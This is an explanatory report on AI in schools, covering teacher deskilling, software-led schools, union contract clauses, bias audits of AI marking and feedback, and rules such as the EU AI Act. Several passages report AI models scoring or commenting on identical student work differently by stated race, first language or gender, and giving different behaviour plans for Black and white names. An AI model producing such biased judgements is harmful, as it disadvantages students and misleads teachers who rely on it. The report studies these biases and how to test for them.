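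*AI in schools and colleges*, by Jones, reports the National Education Union's 2026 survey in England. More than half of the teachers used AI to create resources, and nearly half of the primary teachers had used it to plan lessons. Only 14% agreed with the government's plans for personalised learning with AI, and the main objections concerned teaching skills and human contact. People with strong views are more likely to answer a union's survey, so 14% may understate support. Teachers can consistently like AI tools they chose themselves and oppose ones the government chooses for them. Jones, who used to work in the union's policy team, asks what expertise and authority teachers can claim once opaque software makes decisions about content and method.

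Some unions want to go further. The Massachusetts Teachers Association's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and EdTech* (2026) calls for keeping AI out of public education until people fully understand its risks. Outside the unions, Buck's *Why Teachers Shouldn’t Offload Their Busywork to AI* (2026) rejects the growing consensus that teachers' own use of AI is harmless.

### The case for making the work easier

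Andrew Old, a teacher in England who writes an education blog, doubts that good resources deskill anyone. In *Deskilling Teachers Part 3*, Old (2026) accepts that people learn to teach through experience because it gives them feedback. But he argues that leaving teachers to discover everything for themselves is a poor way to train them, and that nobody should assume stress and long hours improve their skills.

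Kirabo Jackson and Alexey Makarin (2018) randomly gave some American middle school mathematics teachers access to a library of ready-made lessons. When teachers also had online support in using the lessons, students' scores rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and the students of weaker teachers gained the most.

Bridge International Academies, a private chain that began in Kenya, is a harder case for both sides. Its teachers read detailed lesson scripts from tablets. They had less formal education than public school teachers, earned less and worked longer hours, so the whole sequence Braverman described had taken place. Guthrie Gray-Lobe and colleagues (2022) used a scholarship lottery to study the schools and found that, after two years, primary pupils who had enrolled were ahead by the equivalent of 0.89 years of schooling.

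Doucet treats Bridge as a warning, and says governments concluded that it violated children's right to qualified teachers. Both accounts can be true. The scripts may not explain all of the gains, because the alternative for these children was often a school where teachers missed many lessons, and Bridge also monitored its staff closely. The result shows that deskilled teaching can be better than what some children have now, but not that scripts would help a class with a capable teacher. Benjamin Piper and colleagues (2018) found that teachers' guides in poorer countries improved learning, but that the most heavily scripted guides worked somewhat less well than simpler ones.

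These results may not apply to AI. Specialists wrote the lessons in these studies, whereas a chatbot writes a new plan for each request, and nobody has tried that plan with a class. A school that accepts Old's argument should first give its teachers a shared set of good lessons, then let them use AI to adapt those lessons.

The shortage of teachers is the other main argument for automation. Doucet cites a projected worldwide shortfall of nearly 44 million primary and secondary teachers by 2030. On this argument, it is better for teachers to lose some practice at planning than for pupils to have an exhausted teacher or none. This supports tools that teachers want, but is weaker for tools that schools impose. Traianou and colleagues found that teachers with standardised curricula felt just as overworked as those without. Jack Worth and Jens Van den Brande (2020) found that teachers in England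 with more autonomy were more likely to intend to stay, though heads may also give more freedom to teachers who are already content.

### New teachers

An experienced teacher can compare an AI lesson plan with hundreds of lessons she has taught, which a new teacher can't do. Mishra argues that experts quietly repair faulty AI output, while novices often don't notice the fault, however much they care about their students. In the Norwegian trial, AI improved novices' performance without any clear effect on their learning. The seven inexperienced doctors found polyps in 31.9% of procedures before AI and 39.5% with it. After the researchers took it away, the rate was about where it had started, once they allowed for differences between the doctors.

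School leaders saw the same danger in ready-made curricula. In *The de-skilling dilemma*, Hussain and Ford argue that relying on such curricula can hold back teachers early in their careers. In Tes, a teacher recalls designing most of the courses they taught in their first years, with little guidance. The teacher calls the workload unsustainable but says it forced them to think hard about how lessons fit together, which they now rarely see teachers do.

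Old is right that this was a bad way to train anyone. Yet a new teacher who only ever receives finished plans won't learn to make them. The research on worked examples offers a way to combine the two views, because beginners learn from studying good solutions and then need to produce their own. No trial has tested this with teachers, but a department could reasonably try these stages:

| Stage | Planning | Marking |
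|---|---|---|
| First term | Teach the department's tested lessons, and have a mentor explain why each part is there | Mark a few pieces with the mentor and compare judgements |
| Rest of the first year | Plan one lesson a week without AI, then ask a colleague or AI to criticise it | Mark ten pieces from each class set before seeing any AI marks |
| Second year | Plan a whole unit, using AI for materials | Check AI marks alone, with a mentor sampling the results |

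One lesson a week comes to nearly 40 in a school year. New teachers in England already teach a timetable 10% lighter than their colleagues' in the first year and 5% lighter in the second, so they have the time if the school protects it. New teachers used to get this training through their ordinary planning and marking, so a department that automates its marking has to reintroduce that practice deliberately.

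### Schools where the software leads

Alpha School, a private American chain that began in Austin, Texas, uses software as the main source of teaching. Students spend about two hours a day on academic subjects, using programs that choose the next lesson based on their answers. Adults called guides motivate and coach them, and afternoon workshops cover skills such as public speaking. Much of the software provides adaptive practice rather than a chatbot.

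The company says that its students learn at least twice as fast as others, based on its own analysis of their progress in a widely used standardised test. No independent study with a comparison group had appeared by the end of 2025. Tuition at many campuses is $40,000 a year or more, so the students already differ from most others when they enrol. When a related online school applied to open in Pennsylvania, the state's education department refused in January 2025 and called the teaching model untested. Arizona had approved a similar application a few weeks earlier.

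Independent studies of related models give little support for the claim. Stanford University's CREDO centre (2015) matched students at American online charter schools with similar students at ordinary schools. Each year, the online students made less progress in mathematics, by the equivalent of 180 days of teaching, or a full school year. Those students mostly worked at home, without guides. Douglas Ready and colleagues (2019) evaluated a more similar model, Teach to One, in Elizabeth, New Jersey, where software chose each student's mathematics lesson every day and teachers taught some of the lessons. They found no clear gain on state tests.

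Alpha's guides may be its most important feature, since the trials of AI tutors suggest that many students hardly use the software unless somebody makes them. Alpha reportedly pays guides well, so automation doesn't always mean low wages. But a guide who doesn't know chemistry can't tell when the software's explanation has failed, and a school copying Alpha on a smaller budget would probably spend less on guides. O'Brien, a former principal whom Jacobs quotes on her education blog, would rather train teachers in clear, explicit instruction than build robots with a human facilitator alongside.

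An official deciding on such a school should ask for unaided test results for everyone who enrolled, including those who left, and compare them with the results of applicants who lost an admissions lottery.

### Protections to put in writing

Sparks (2025), in *AI Is Changing Teaching, But Few Labor Contracts Reflect It*, found that only a handful of American districts had begun to address AI in their labor contracts, and that little more than one in ten had a policy on teachers' use of it. Talks in Ithaca, New York, broke down partly because the union wanted to bar the district from replacing staff with generative AI. The district did not want to bind future boards on a technology whose value nobody could yet judge.

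The St. Paul union won some of the first AI clauses in an American school contract. AFT (2026) has collected others, mostly from universities. The table compares these clauses with the protections a school or union might want.

| Protection | Wording already agreed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Right to override | University of Michigan library, archive and museum staff use AI at their own professional discretion | Software that makes recommendations about a student |
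| Time to plan without AI | None in these agreements | Everything |
| A say in buying | St. Paul teachers take part in choosing, buying, introducing and assessing new tools | Whether they can refuse one |
| Limits on judging teachers | St. Paul cannot discipline, forcibly transfer or decline to renew teachers based solely on AI data | Decisions based mostly on AI data |
| Jobs | Eastern Illinois University will not lay off union staff as a direct result of generative AI | Posts that the university leaves empty |

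How well a contract protects teachers' jobs from AI depends on its exact wording. The St. Paul union wanted to stop the district from cutting jobs, hours or pay because of AI. It settled for a promise that no member would lose their job as an "immediate and foreseeable result" of the district introducing it. The district can therefore still leave a retiring teacher's post empty and buy software. A stronger clause would guarantee every class a qualified teacher, which would protect students as well as staff.

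Seattle's union has asked for more in a June 2026 proposal, which is not an agreement. SEA (2026) would bar the district from using AI that reduces or replaces members' work without the union's written consent. But it defines AI to include any software that does tasks normally requiring human intelligence, such as speech recognition. Read literally, the clause would require consent for a program that types up a teacher's dictated notes. A narrower clause, covering software that plans, teaches, marks or makes decisions about students, would be easier to defend.

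Teachers' say in buying AI tools works best before the school signs a contract. Rockdale 84, a district in Illinois, has a committee of four union and district representatives who advise the school board on AI tools and training. Heartland Community College, also in Illinois, must show its AI committee the supplier's contract on request. A school without a union can adopt both practices, and can also have teachers try any tool for a few weeks before paying for a year.

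The unions also have agreements with suppliers. *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026) describes legally enforceable protections for student and teacher data, which Microsoft was to offer to every American district from 1 November. AFT (2026) announced a binding agreement with Anthropic on safety, privacy and transparency later that month. The AFT also runs a $23 million training academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its members have reason to read these agreements carefully. The agreements may protect teachers' data, but a teacher's right to reject a suggested lesson depends on her employer.

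Time to plan without AI costs the most, which may be why it is missing. Schools in England must already give teachers at least 10% of their timetabled teaching time for planning and marking. A school could promise not to cut that time or add classes because AI has made planning faster. It could also set aside one department meeting a month for teachers to plan a lesson together from scratch without AI.

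A school could give teachers the right to override any AI recommendation about a lesson, mark or student without asking first. They would explain their reasons afterwards if the school asked. The software has to make overriding easy, because few teachers will use the right if accepting a suggestion takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form. The school should also promise not to count overrides when it appraises teachers. Otherwise a teacher who rejects 40% of the suggestions, perhaps because her class has many students who are new to English, will look uncooperative beside a colleague who accepts them all.

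## Checking a practice for effectiveness and fairness before automating it

Teachers who can override software can correct its mistakes one at a time. This helps little when a program gives every class the same weak lesson, or when each mark looks reasonable but marks for students who are new to English tend to be too low. A school has to find such problems before it automates the work.

Automation can spread bad practice in three ways. Developers may base a tool on weak teaching methods, they may train it on people's biased judgements, or schools may distribute it unequally, so that poorer students get software while richer ones get teachers.

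### Tools built on weak teaching

Many teachers try to match lessons to students' "learning styles", with diagrams for "visual" learners and talk for "auditory" ones. Harold Pashler, Robert Bjork and colleagues reviewed the research in 2008 and found almost no sound evidence that this helps. Yet in surveys that Philip Newton and Atharva Salvi pooled in 2020, 89% of educators believed in matching lessons to learning styles. Making three versions of every worksheet used to take an evening, which limited the waste, but a chatbot removes that limit by making them in a minute.

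Recall work is a less clear-cut case. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) used Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks tasks in six levels: remembering, understanding, applying, analysing, evaluating and creating. It found that chatbots' civics lessons rarely required higher-level thinking, and remembering alone accounted for 45% of the activities. Asking the chatbots for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. In the plans from Google's Gemini, 85% of the extension tasks reached the top three levels, compared with 9% of the tasks in the lesson itself. Many students never do extension tasks, and those who do them at home can have a chatbot do them.

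A low level on Bloom's scale doesn't prove that teaching is weak. Recall practice is among the best-supported teaching methods, but the "remembering" activities in these plans included listening to a presentation, which is not recall practice. The scale classifies the thinking a task requires, and Trust and colleagues did not test the plans with students. In a small Turkish study, 24 third graders were taught mathematics for five weeks using ChatGPT's plans, and 15 were taught using their teachers' plans. Average scores rose from 38 to 61 in the ChatGPT group and from 34 to 55 in the teacher-planned group. The groups were too small to rule out a real difference, but nothing in the results suggests that the AI plans did harm.

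Those civics plans came from 2024 models. Liu (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans*, reports that plans from newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still set objectives mostly at the levels of remembering and understanding. This evidence is thin because it covers only 15 plans on one physics topic. The paper also dates the plans to June 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5, so either the date or the model's name is wrong.

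More specific requests can help. In *From Memorization to Creation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models write 20,700 questions, in some cases telling them which topic and which of Bloom's levels to aim for. With one model, this raised the share of questions that asked for higher-order thinking by 11.5%. Several of the researchers work for Squirrel Ai Learning, which sells tutoring software, and other AI models judged the questions. Still, if the wording matters, a supplier that fixes it inside its product is choosing the level of thinking for every class that uses the product.

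Wayne Holmes of University College London argues in *The Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence and Education* (2023), a report for Education International, that most AI tools for students aim to take over one of the teacher's functions, and that many "embed primitive approaches to pedagogy". He says that "personalised" software overemphasises individual paths and can make students' results more uniform, and that companies decide what and how students learn while teachers become operators. He adds that little independent evidence at scale supports the claimed benefits, so a school may be paying to spread poor teaching more widely.

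Since Holmes wrote in 2023, trials of AI tutors have found some gains and several cases of no gain. He counts at least twenty types of AI in education and says that nobody can make general claims about whether they work, which weakens his own general complaint and supports checking each tool separately. He would like AI to use "constructivist" methods, in which students build understanding through activity and critical thinking. A school should check those too, since beginners often learn more from a worked example than from working things out themselves.

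### Tools that learn from biased judgements

An AI marker usually learns from essays that people have already marked. If those people marked a dialect harshly, the software treats the harsh marks as correct. Barnes, Danish and colleagues (2024) warn in *Toward Ethical and Just AI in Education Research* that unfairness in the data becomes systematic, and harder to address, once developers have built a model on it. Eynon gives the example of dyslexia in *Algorithmic bias and discrimination through digitalization in education*. Children from different social backgrounds are diagnosed at different rates, so a model trained on school records partly learns who got a diagnosis rather than who has dyslexia.

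*Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) is the largest recent test comparing AI essay scoring across writers' first languages. An AI model scored 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, by writers with 11 first languages. Trained markers had already placed each essay in a low, medium or high band. The model gave the same band to 78% of the essays and was almost never two bands out.

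The mistakes behind that average varied by the writers' language. Among essays that human markers had rated high, the model lowered 14% of those by German speakers to medium, but 48% of those by Japanese speakers. Among essays the markers had rated low, it raised about half of those by speakers of European languages and a third of those by speakers of Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

Bias in the model could explain the gap, but as Gayed acknowledges, the bands may also be too coarse to show real differences in quality. Human markers put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and only 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the German speakers' essays were probably further above the border on average. Even a fair scorer that made random mistakes would then move more of the Japanese speakers' essays down. The public data include only the bands, so they can't show how much of the gap is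 unfair.

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026), two researchers from an American high school, trained older kinds of scoring software on about 31,000 essays. Relative to human marks, one program scored strong second-language writers about 0.10 lower than strong native speakers on a scale from 0 to 1, and another scored them 0.20 lower. When Fan and Yun retrained the first program on pairs of essays with equal human marks, one from each group, the gap shrank by 40% and agreement with human markers improved. The paper is small and did not test chatbots, but it suggests that a scorer can be made fairer without becoming less accurate.

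Bias of this kind isn't inevitable. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that automated scorers for a French exam showed no bias by gender, task or usual language on a new set of essays. On another sample, one of ten versions of the model showed a small bias.

### Feedback that changes with a label

Details about a student can also change the score AI gives. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT 3.5 gave identical writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, income and type of school. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) includes a third-grade essay that ChatGPT scored higher when the request called its author "White" than when it said "Black". One essay can't show how often this happens, especially since a chatbot may score the same essay differently on two tries.

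*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026), a more systematic study, looked at comments instead of scores. It had four AI models comment on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders, repeating the request for each essay and changing only a sentence about the student. When the sentence described an English language learner, the comments had more on spelling, grammar and verb forms and less on evidence and argument. Words typical of such feedback rose from 4.9% of the words counted to 8.7%. When it described a Black student, the comments had more praise and more about personal experience and leadership. When it described a white student, the same essay got more advice on evidence and structure.

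Some tailoring makes sense, since a student who is new to English may want help with verbs. But if comments on grammar crowd out comments on reasoning, the student loses the chance to improve the argument. Tan and colleagues did not test whether the feedback made anyone's writing worse. When the request contained only a name, such as Lakisha or Emily, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

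Details inside an essay can also affect the feedback a model gives. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports that replacing gendered words in student essays, such as "he" with "she", shifted the feedback from every model tested. Essays with female wording more often received orders, such as to avoid complex sentences, while those with male wording received suggestions of what the writer "could develop".

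The publication dates of these studies don't reliably show which models they tested. The study of eighth graders' essays appeared in 2026 but used models from 2024 or earlier, and Gayed used one from 2025. Newer models may be fairer, but nobody can assume so, because the size of a bias, and even its direction, can differ between versions of a model (*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026).

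### Annie, Lakeesha and Kareem

The test that attracted the most attention examined behaviour plans, which set out how staff should respond to a student who disrupts lessons. Common Sense Media (2025), an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, assessed four AI assistants for teachers and rated them a moderate risk. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes how the nonprofit's researchers tested two of them, from MagicSchool and Google. They entered the same description of a student who struggled with reading and acted aggressively 100 times, 50 with names Americans associate with white students and 50 with names they associate with Black students. Half the names were girls' and half boys'.

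For Annie, Google's tool recommended "consistent non-escalating responses" and positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and reinforcement. Kareem's plan was to define expectations and teach replacement behaviours, and it did not mention reinforcement. Education Week (2025) reports that the researchers found a pattern of such differences over many tests.

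Google switched off the shortcut to its tool while it did more testing. Google and MagicSchool both told Chalkbeat that they could not reproduce the result, and MagicSchool said that it tells users not to enter students' names. The size of the bias is unclear because the news accounts don't give the share of plans that differed. Three examples are weak evidence because AI text varies from one request to the next. The companies' failure to reproduce the result is equally hard to judge without their methods. No outside group appears to have published a repeat of the test on 2026 models.

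The test shows why a teacher's review would not catch this kind of bias. Each plan looked acceptable alone, and the differences appeared only across a large number of plans. A teacher who asks for a plan for Kareem does not see the plan Annie would have got.

AI behaviour plans also have a problem unrelated to students' names. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants* advises against them because a good plan draws on several sources of information over a long time, while the software works from a short description. A test for bias would not detect this problem if the plans were equally bad for every student.

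### Software for some students, teachers for others

A fair and effective tool can still widen gaps if some schools use it alongside teachers and others instead of them. Dieterle, Dede and Walker (2022), in *The cyclical ethical effects of using artificial intelligence in education*, describe five "divides", each of which feeds the next:

1. Access: some students lack a good device or internet connection.
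2. Representation: those students produce little data, so developers' data describe other people.
3. Algorithms: software built on those data suits the missing students less well.
4. Interpretation: teachers without training misread its output or trust it too much.
5. Citizenship: the resulting decisions add up over the years, and affect skills, income, health and civic life.

A rural student with a poor connection may do little practice on a mathematics platform that its developers tuned on city students. The platform recommends a course that is too easy for her, and a busy counsellor accepts the recommendation. Dieterle and colleagues call this a vicious cycle. They argue that people can make it a virtuous one by taking more responsibility at each stage, for example by asking developers whose data they used and how they keep checking for bias.

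The evidence is stronger for the separate links than for the whole cycle. In 2018, about 30% of American public school students lacked an adequate connection or device at home, and 17% lacked both. After schools closed in 2020, the use of educational software recovered sooner in richer districts than in poorer ones. The paper's example of the link from data to performance is facial recognition, which misclassified darker-skinned women until researchers used a more balanced set of faces. But adding more data from a group won't always fix the problem. In essay scoring, Chinese speakers had written more of the essays used to adapt Gayed's model than any other group in the test, yet their essays still scored below average for their bands.

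The access figures also predate ChatGPT, which students can use on a phone. Access to the software may now matter less than what accompanies it. Eynon cites studies which found that schools in richer and poorer areas use technology differently, in ways that help steer students towards different futures. In the University of Maryland's trial, grades fell most among students who were the first in their family to attend university.

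There is little direct evidence that poorer students are getting AI in place of teachers, and Alpha School's high fees mostly keep them out. The more likely danger is that a school that can't fill a physics post will buy an AI tutoring program instead. The program may be better than a string of substitutes, and in that sense fair to this year's students. But it also makes the vacancy easier for officials to ignore, so the school should keep advertising the job.

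### Compared with what students get now

Supporters of automation can reply that human teaching is biased and uneven too. In a 2020 experiment, David Quinn asked about 1,500 American teachers to judge a second grader's writing, which mentioned a brother called Dashawn in one version and Connor in the other. Teachers who read the Dashawn version were about 5 percentage points less likely to say the writing was at grade level. Jason Okonofua and Jennifer Eberhardt found in 2015 that teachers who read about a student misbehaving twice wanted harsher discipline when the student had a typically Black name. Tan and colleagues point out that the extra praise and thinner criticism in the AI comments also resemble what earlier research found in teachers' responses to minority students' work.

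Human lesson plans vary in quality too. In *Bots and Beginners* (Kessner and Kaka, 2025), ten teacher educators rated six social studies plans without knowing who wrote them. The three AI plans scored higher than the three by trainee teachers for clarity, structure and inquiry, although the trainees' plans sometimes had more depth. Six plans is a very small sample, and experienced teachers' plans would be harder to outscore. But many teachers download materials from online marketplaces instead of writing plans from scratch, and Trust and colleagues cite reviews that rate much of this material low to moderate in quality.

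A school that rejects a marking tool because it is biased may be keeping a way of marking that is worse. But software can spread a bias more widely than one teacher can. A harsh teacher affects perhaps 150 students in a year, and their next teacher may be generous. If every school in a district buys the same tool, a student who loses marks to its bias will lose them every year.

Software is also easier to test. It can mark the same essay under ten different names in a few minutes, while a teacher would remember the essay. But teachers can improve. When the teachers in Quinn's study used a marking scheme with clear criteria, the gap between Dashawn's and Connor's siblings disappeared. It is therefore fairer to compare software with teachers who have a good marking scheme, since a school can provide one for much less than the price of software.

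### The check, in order

1. Name the practice. "AI feedback" is too vague to look up. "Students get comments on a paragraph within a day and then rewrite it" is specific enough.

2. Find evidence that the practice works without AI. Learning styles fail here, and short recall quizzes pass. A practice with no evidence may still be worth trying, but by hand and in one or two classes, where stopping is cheap.

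3. Compare classes that use the AI version with similar classes that don't, on an unaided test some weeks later. To have a good chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 SD, a trial needs about 400 students in each group, and more if it assigns whole classes. Most schools will have to rely on outside trials for gains of that size and use their own to catch serious harm.

4. Break the results down by group, such as first language, race, sex, disability, family income and earlier attainment. An average can hide a loss in any of them.

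5. Repeat with names swapped. Give the tool the same work with only the name changed, then with a label such as "English language learner". Run each version several times, to separate the effect of the name from the tool's ordinary variation.

6. Set a result that would end the tool's use, and decide who will act on it, before the trial starts. After a year of payments and training, staff will find reasons to keep almost anything. Repeat the check whenever the supplier changes the model.

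Swapping names can miss bias in two ways. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research by Tonneau and colleagues, who ran 14.8 million requests and found that different signals of the same group changed AI responses in only partly overlapping ways. A tool may therefore show no bias when names are swapped but still be biased when a student's race is stated or the student writes in a dialect. Swapping names also detects only bias that depends on information about the student. If a tool is harsh on the way language learners write, it will be just as harsh whatever the name, and only the breakdown by group will reveal it.

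### A marking tool that is wrong 6% of the time

Suppose a group of schools tries a marking tool on 1,000 essays, 800 by native English speakers and 200 by language learners. Two experienced markers first agree on the right mark for each essay, without seeing the tool's marks. The tool marks 4% of the native speakers' essays too low (32 essays) and 14% of the language learners' (28 essays). Overall, it marks 60 essays too low, or 6%.

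The supplier can truthfully advertise the 6%, but a language learner is three and a half times as likely as a native speaker to get a mark that is too low. Language learners wrote a fifth of the essays but get nearly half of these marks.

Whether a school should use the tool depends on how well its own teachers mark. The table shows how many of the same 1,000 essays the tool and the teachers at each of two invented schools would mark too low.

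| Marker | Native speakers (800) | Language learners (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 32 (4%) | 28 (14%) | 60 (6%) |
| Teachers at school A | 64 (8%) | 16 (8%) | 80 (8%) |
| Teachers at school B | 40 (5%) | 40 (20%) | 80 (8%) |

Teachers at both schools are wrong 8% of the time, so the tool would reduce the overall error rate equally at each. At school B, it would be better for both groups, despite its bias. At school A, it would spare 32 native speakers a wrongly low mark but give one to 12 more language learners. School A could have the tool mark the native speakers' essays and its teachers mark the rest. That would leave 48 wrongly low marks, fewer than either the tool or the teachers would give alone, though the teachers would see less of what the 800 native speakers think.

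A school that tried this alone might miss the problem. With 100 essays, 20 of them by language learners, it would expect about three essays in each group to be marked too low. The equal counts would hide an error rate about four times as high for language learners. There is also about a 5% chance that none of the 20 would be marked too low. Schools can get a clearer answer by pooling essays and including as many by language learners as by native speakers. If two people each marked all 400 essays in a pool, at ten minutes an essay, they would need about 133 hours in total, or 13 hours for each of ten schools.

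The schools should also count marks that are too high, because a student who gets one may miss out on help. The experienced markers may be biased too. They can mark without seeing names, but they can't avoid seeing the grammar, so the marking scheme has to state how much grammar counts.

The schools might agree in advance to stop using the tool for any group whose work it marks too low more often than teachers do. Under that rule, school A would stop using it for language learners' essays. School B would keep using it and press the supplier to reduce the 14%.

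## Using ethical frameworks and rules to govern these decisions

Schools choose whether to check an AI tool carefully before buying it, and can buy one after only a sales demonstration. Researchers, international bodies and governments have tried to make such checks more common. Some have written ethical frameworks, which are sets of principles or standards to guide how people build, buy and use AI, and others have passed laws.

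One way to judge a framework is to ask which of its clauses would stop a particular bad decision. For example, a 15-year-old might have a general chatbot write her essay at home. A school might set final grades with the marking tool that marks 14% of language learners' essays too low, compared with 4% of native speakers'. A chain of schools might have AI write every lesson as a script that its teachers may not change.

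### Who wrote the rules, and who has to follow them

Most writing on the ethics of AI concerns data and algorithms, such as whether people consented to the use of their data. Holmes (2022), in *Ethics of AI in Education*, argues that schools need an ethics of teaching as well. He and nine other researchers drafted a "community-wide" framework that adds questions about what the learning is for, which teaching method the software uses, whether it replaces or supports the teacher, and who gets access. On this view, a tool could protect students' privacy and still be unethical because it teaches badly.

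The researchers call their framework a "strawman" draft, and nobody has to follow it. Robert Aiken and Richard Epstein proposed firmer principles in 2000, including that systems should not try to replace the teacher, but few researchers adopted them. Holmes also quotes a researcher saying that nobody needs ethical approval to use such a system in normal teaching. A school can give 1,000 students an AI tutor that a university team would usually need a committee's permission to try on 30.

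In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, published guidance on generative AI for governments. It recommends setting a minimum age of 13 for using chatbots independently, testing AI tools for bias, and keeping AI out of activities where it would deprive students of the chance to reason for themselves. In 2024 UNESCO added competency frameworks, with 15 competencies for teachers and 12 for students. These can help ministries plan training, but they don't give teachers the power to refuse AI tools.

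Raffaghelli, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Situated AI ethics*, doubt that one list of principles can work everywhere and warn that checklists encourage superficial ethics. They propose a "situated" framework for examining a decision at five levels, from the individual and the classroom up to the state, cultural norms and the wider world. Researchers in seven countries applied it to their own countries, using policies, news articles and studies. They found that teachers often had to act as moral gatekeepers for AI without the support they needed. In Finland teachers have wide freedom but unclear rules, and in England each school or group of schools decides, with limited ethical guidance.

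These findings rest on experts' reading of documents, and Raffaghelli and colleagues say nobody has rigorously validated their model. The model can help explain why a rule will fail in a particular school, but it doesn't provide the rules themselves.

Besides its rules on cognitive development, England's Department for Education expects suppliers to state each product's purpose, assess its risks, provide a formal complaints procedure and test it with a diverse range of users. Suppliers should also avoid exaggeration and support any claim with "robust and transparent evidence". These expectations are not law. Davies (2026), in *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, welcomed the January 2026 additions as a reflection of what students had asked for, but suspected that many tools already in schools would not meet them.

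Products are not certified against the standards, so each school has to judge for itself whether a product meets them. A certification scheme would let one expert body assess products for more than 20,000 schools. The department has taken a small step towards this by funding a pilot "EdTech Evidence Board", in which the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body, reviews suppliers' evidence. Any certificate would have to specify the product version and expire when the supplier changes the underlying model.

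Policies that took effect in 2026 leave much of the decision to schools. Cedefop's *Croatia* (2026), from the EU's agency for vocational training, reports that the Croatian Academic and Research Network published guidelines in February on responsible use of AI in primary, secondary and vocational schools. The US state of Ohio went further by requiring every public school district to adopt an AI policy by 1 July 2026. The state offered a model policy but let districts write their own, so the law does not guarantee the quality of each policy.

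The EU's AI Act binds suppliers and the schools that use their tools. Since February 2025 it has banned software that infers students' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so a school can't install cameras that rate pupils' boredom. The Act also lists four "high-risk" uses of AI in education, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*: deciding admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should get, and detecting cheating in tests. These uses remain legal, but suppliers will have to look for bias in their data, state how accurate the tool is and build it so that a person can overrule it. A supplier that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

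### The homework chatbot

None of these rules would stop the 15-year-old's chatbot from writing her essay. UNESCO's advice on independent reasoning describes her situation well, but it is addressed to governments, and she is above the minimum age of 13. England's standard on cognitive development would require an AI tutor to withhold the finished essay, but it applies only to products offered for educational use, not to her own account with a general chatbot.

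The AI Act gives her no duties either. The amended text, in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which almost certainly includes homework. The company behind the chatbot, however, has had to make clear to users since 2 August 2026 that they are dealing with a machine. Since 2 December 2026 it has had to put a machine-readable mark on the text its chatbot generates, even if the chatbot is an older one.

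The marking rule may help a school recognise an essay that a student pasted in whole. But the student can still retype it or change the wording, and nobody is required to tell the teacher. An Ohio district could forbid this, but it has no way of watching students do it.

This gap matters because the strongest evidence of harm, the fall in exam scores in the Chinese county, concerns chatbots that students chose for themselves. A school's main way to influence this use is still how it sets and grades assignments.

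### The marking tool

The AI Act covers the marking tool because the school uses its marks for final grades. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) distinguish summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative assessment, which helps students improve. Only summative assessment makes a tool high-risk, though this includes mid-year marks that count towards the final one. The same tool would not be covered by the high-risk rules if it only commented on practice essays, even if its error rates were the same.

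A supplier can't avoid the rules by promising that a teacher will review each mark, because the Commission says human involvement does not change the classification. That is sensible, because people readily accept a machine's mistakes. The Commission would exempt software that checks a teacher's existing marks for inconsistencies, provided a person investigates any it finds. The law therefore places the fewest requirements on software used after the teacher has marked the work, and having the teacher mark first is also the best protection against automation bias.

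The Act sets no maximum gap between groups. A supplier could report the 14% and the 4%, describe its efforts to reduce the difference and argue that it has complied. Nobody yet knows whether a regulator would accept that.

Schools can also take on a supplier's duties by accident. If a school uses a general chatbot to mark final essays, which its maker never intended, the school may legally become the "provider" of a high-risk system. Similarly, in one of the Commission's examples, a learning assistant is high-risk because teachers use its reports to help decide grades.

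The European Commission's draft guidelines on the EU AI Act may define high-risk software too narrowly. The Act's high-risk category covers software that evaluates learning outcomes, even when the results only "steer the learning process", but the Commission says in the guidelines that programs which adjust difficulty to a student's performance are generally not high-risk. Software that kept a student on easy problems all year could therefore avoid the high-risk rules. The student's parents could still argue in court that the Act covers it, since the guidelines aren't binding. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for the guidelines, and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded expected a final version by the end of the year.

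The rules on high-risk uses in education don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the EU AI Act, postponed their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 and gave existing tools more time.

| Marking tool | When the high-risk rules apply |
|---|---|
| Reaches the market after 2 December 2027 | Immediately |
| Already in use, and the supplier later changes its design significantly | From the change |
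| Already in use and unchanged, intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Already in use and unchanged, sold only to private schools | Never |

State schools probably count as public authorities, so a child who started secondary school at 11 in September 2026 could be nearly 15 before the rules protect her from an old tool. Suppliers often replace the models inside their products, which may make the rules apply sooner, but the law is unclear on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

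In England, the Equality Act 2010 might protect the student better than the Department for Education's newer standards, which call for tests with diverse users but don't define an acceptable result. The Act bans indirect discrimination, meaning rules or practices that put people of a particular race or national origin at a disadvantage without good reason. Language learners are not themselves a protected group, but most have a foreign national origin or belong to an ethnic minority. A student could bring a claim against a school that knew about the gap and carried on, though she would first have to find out about it.

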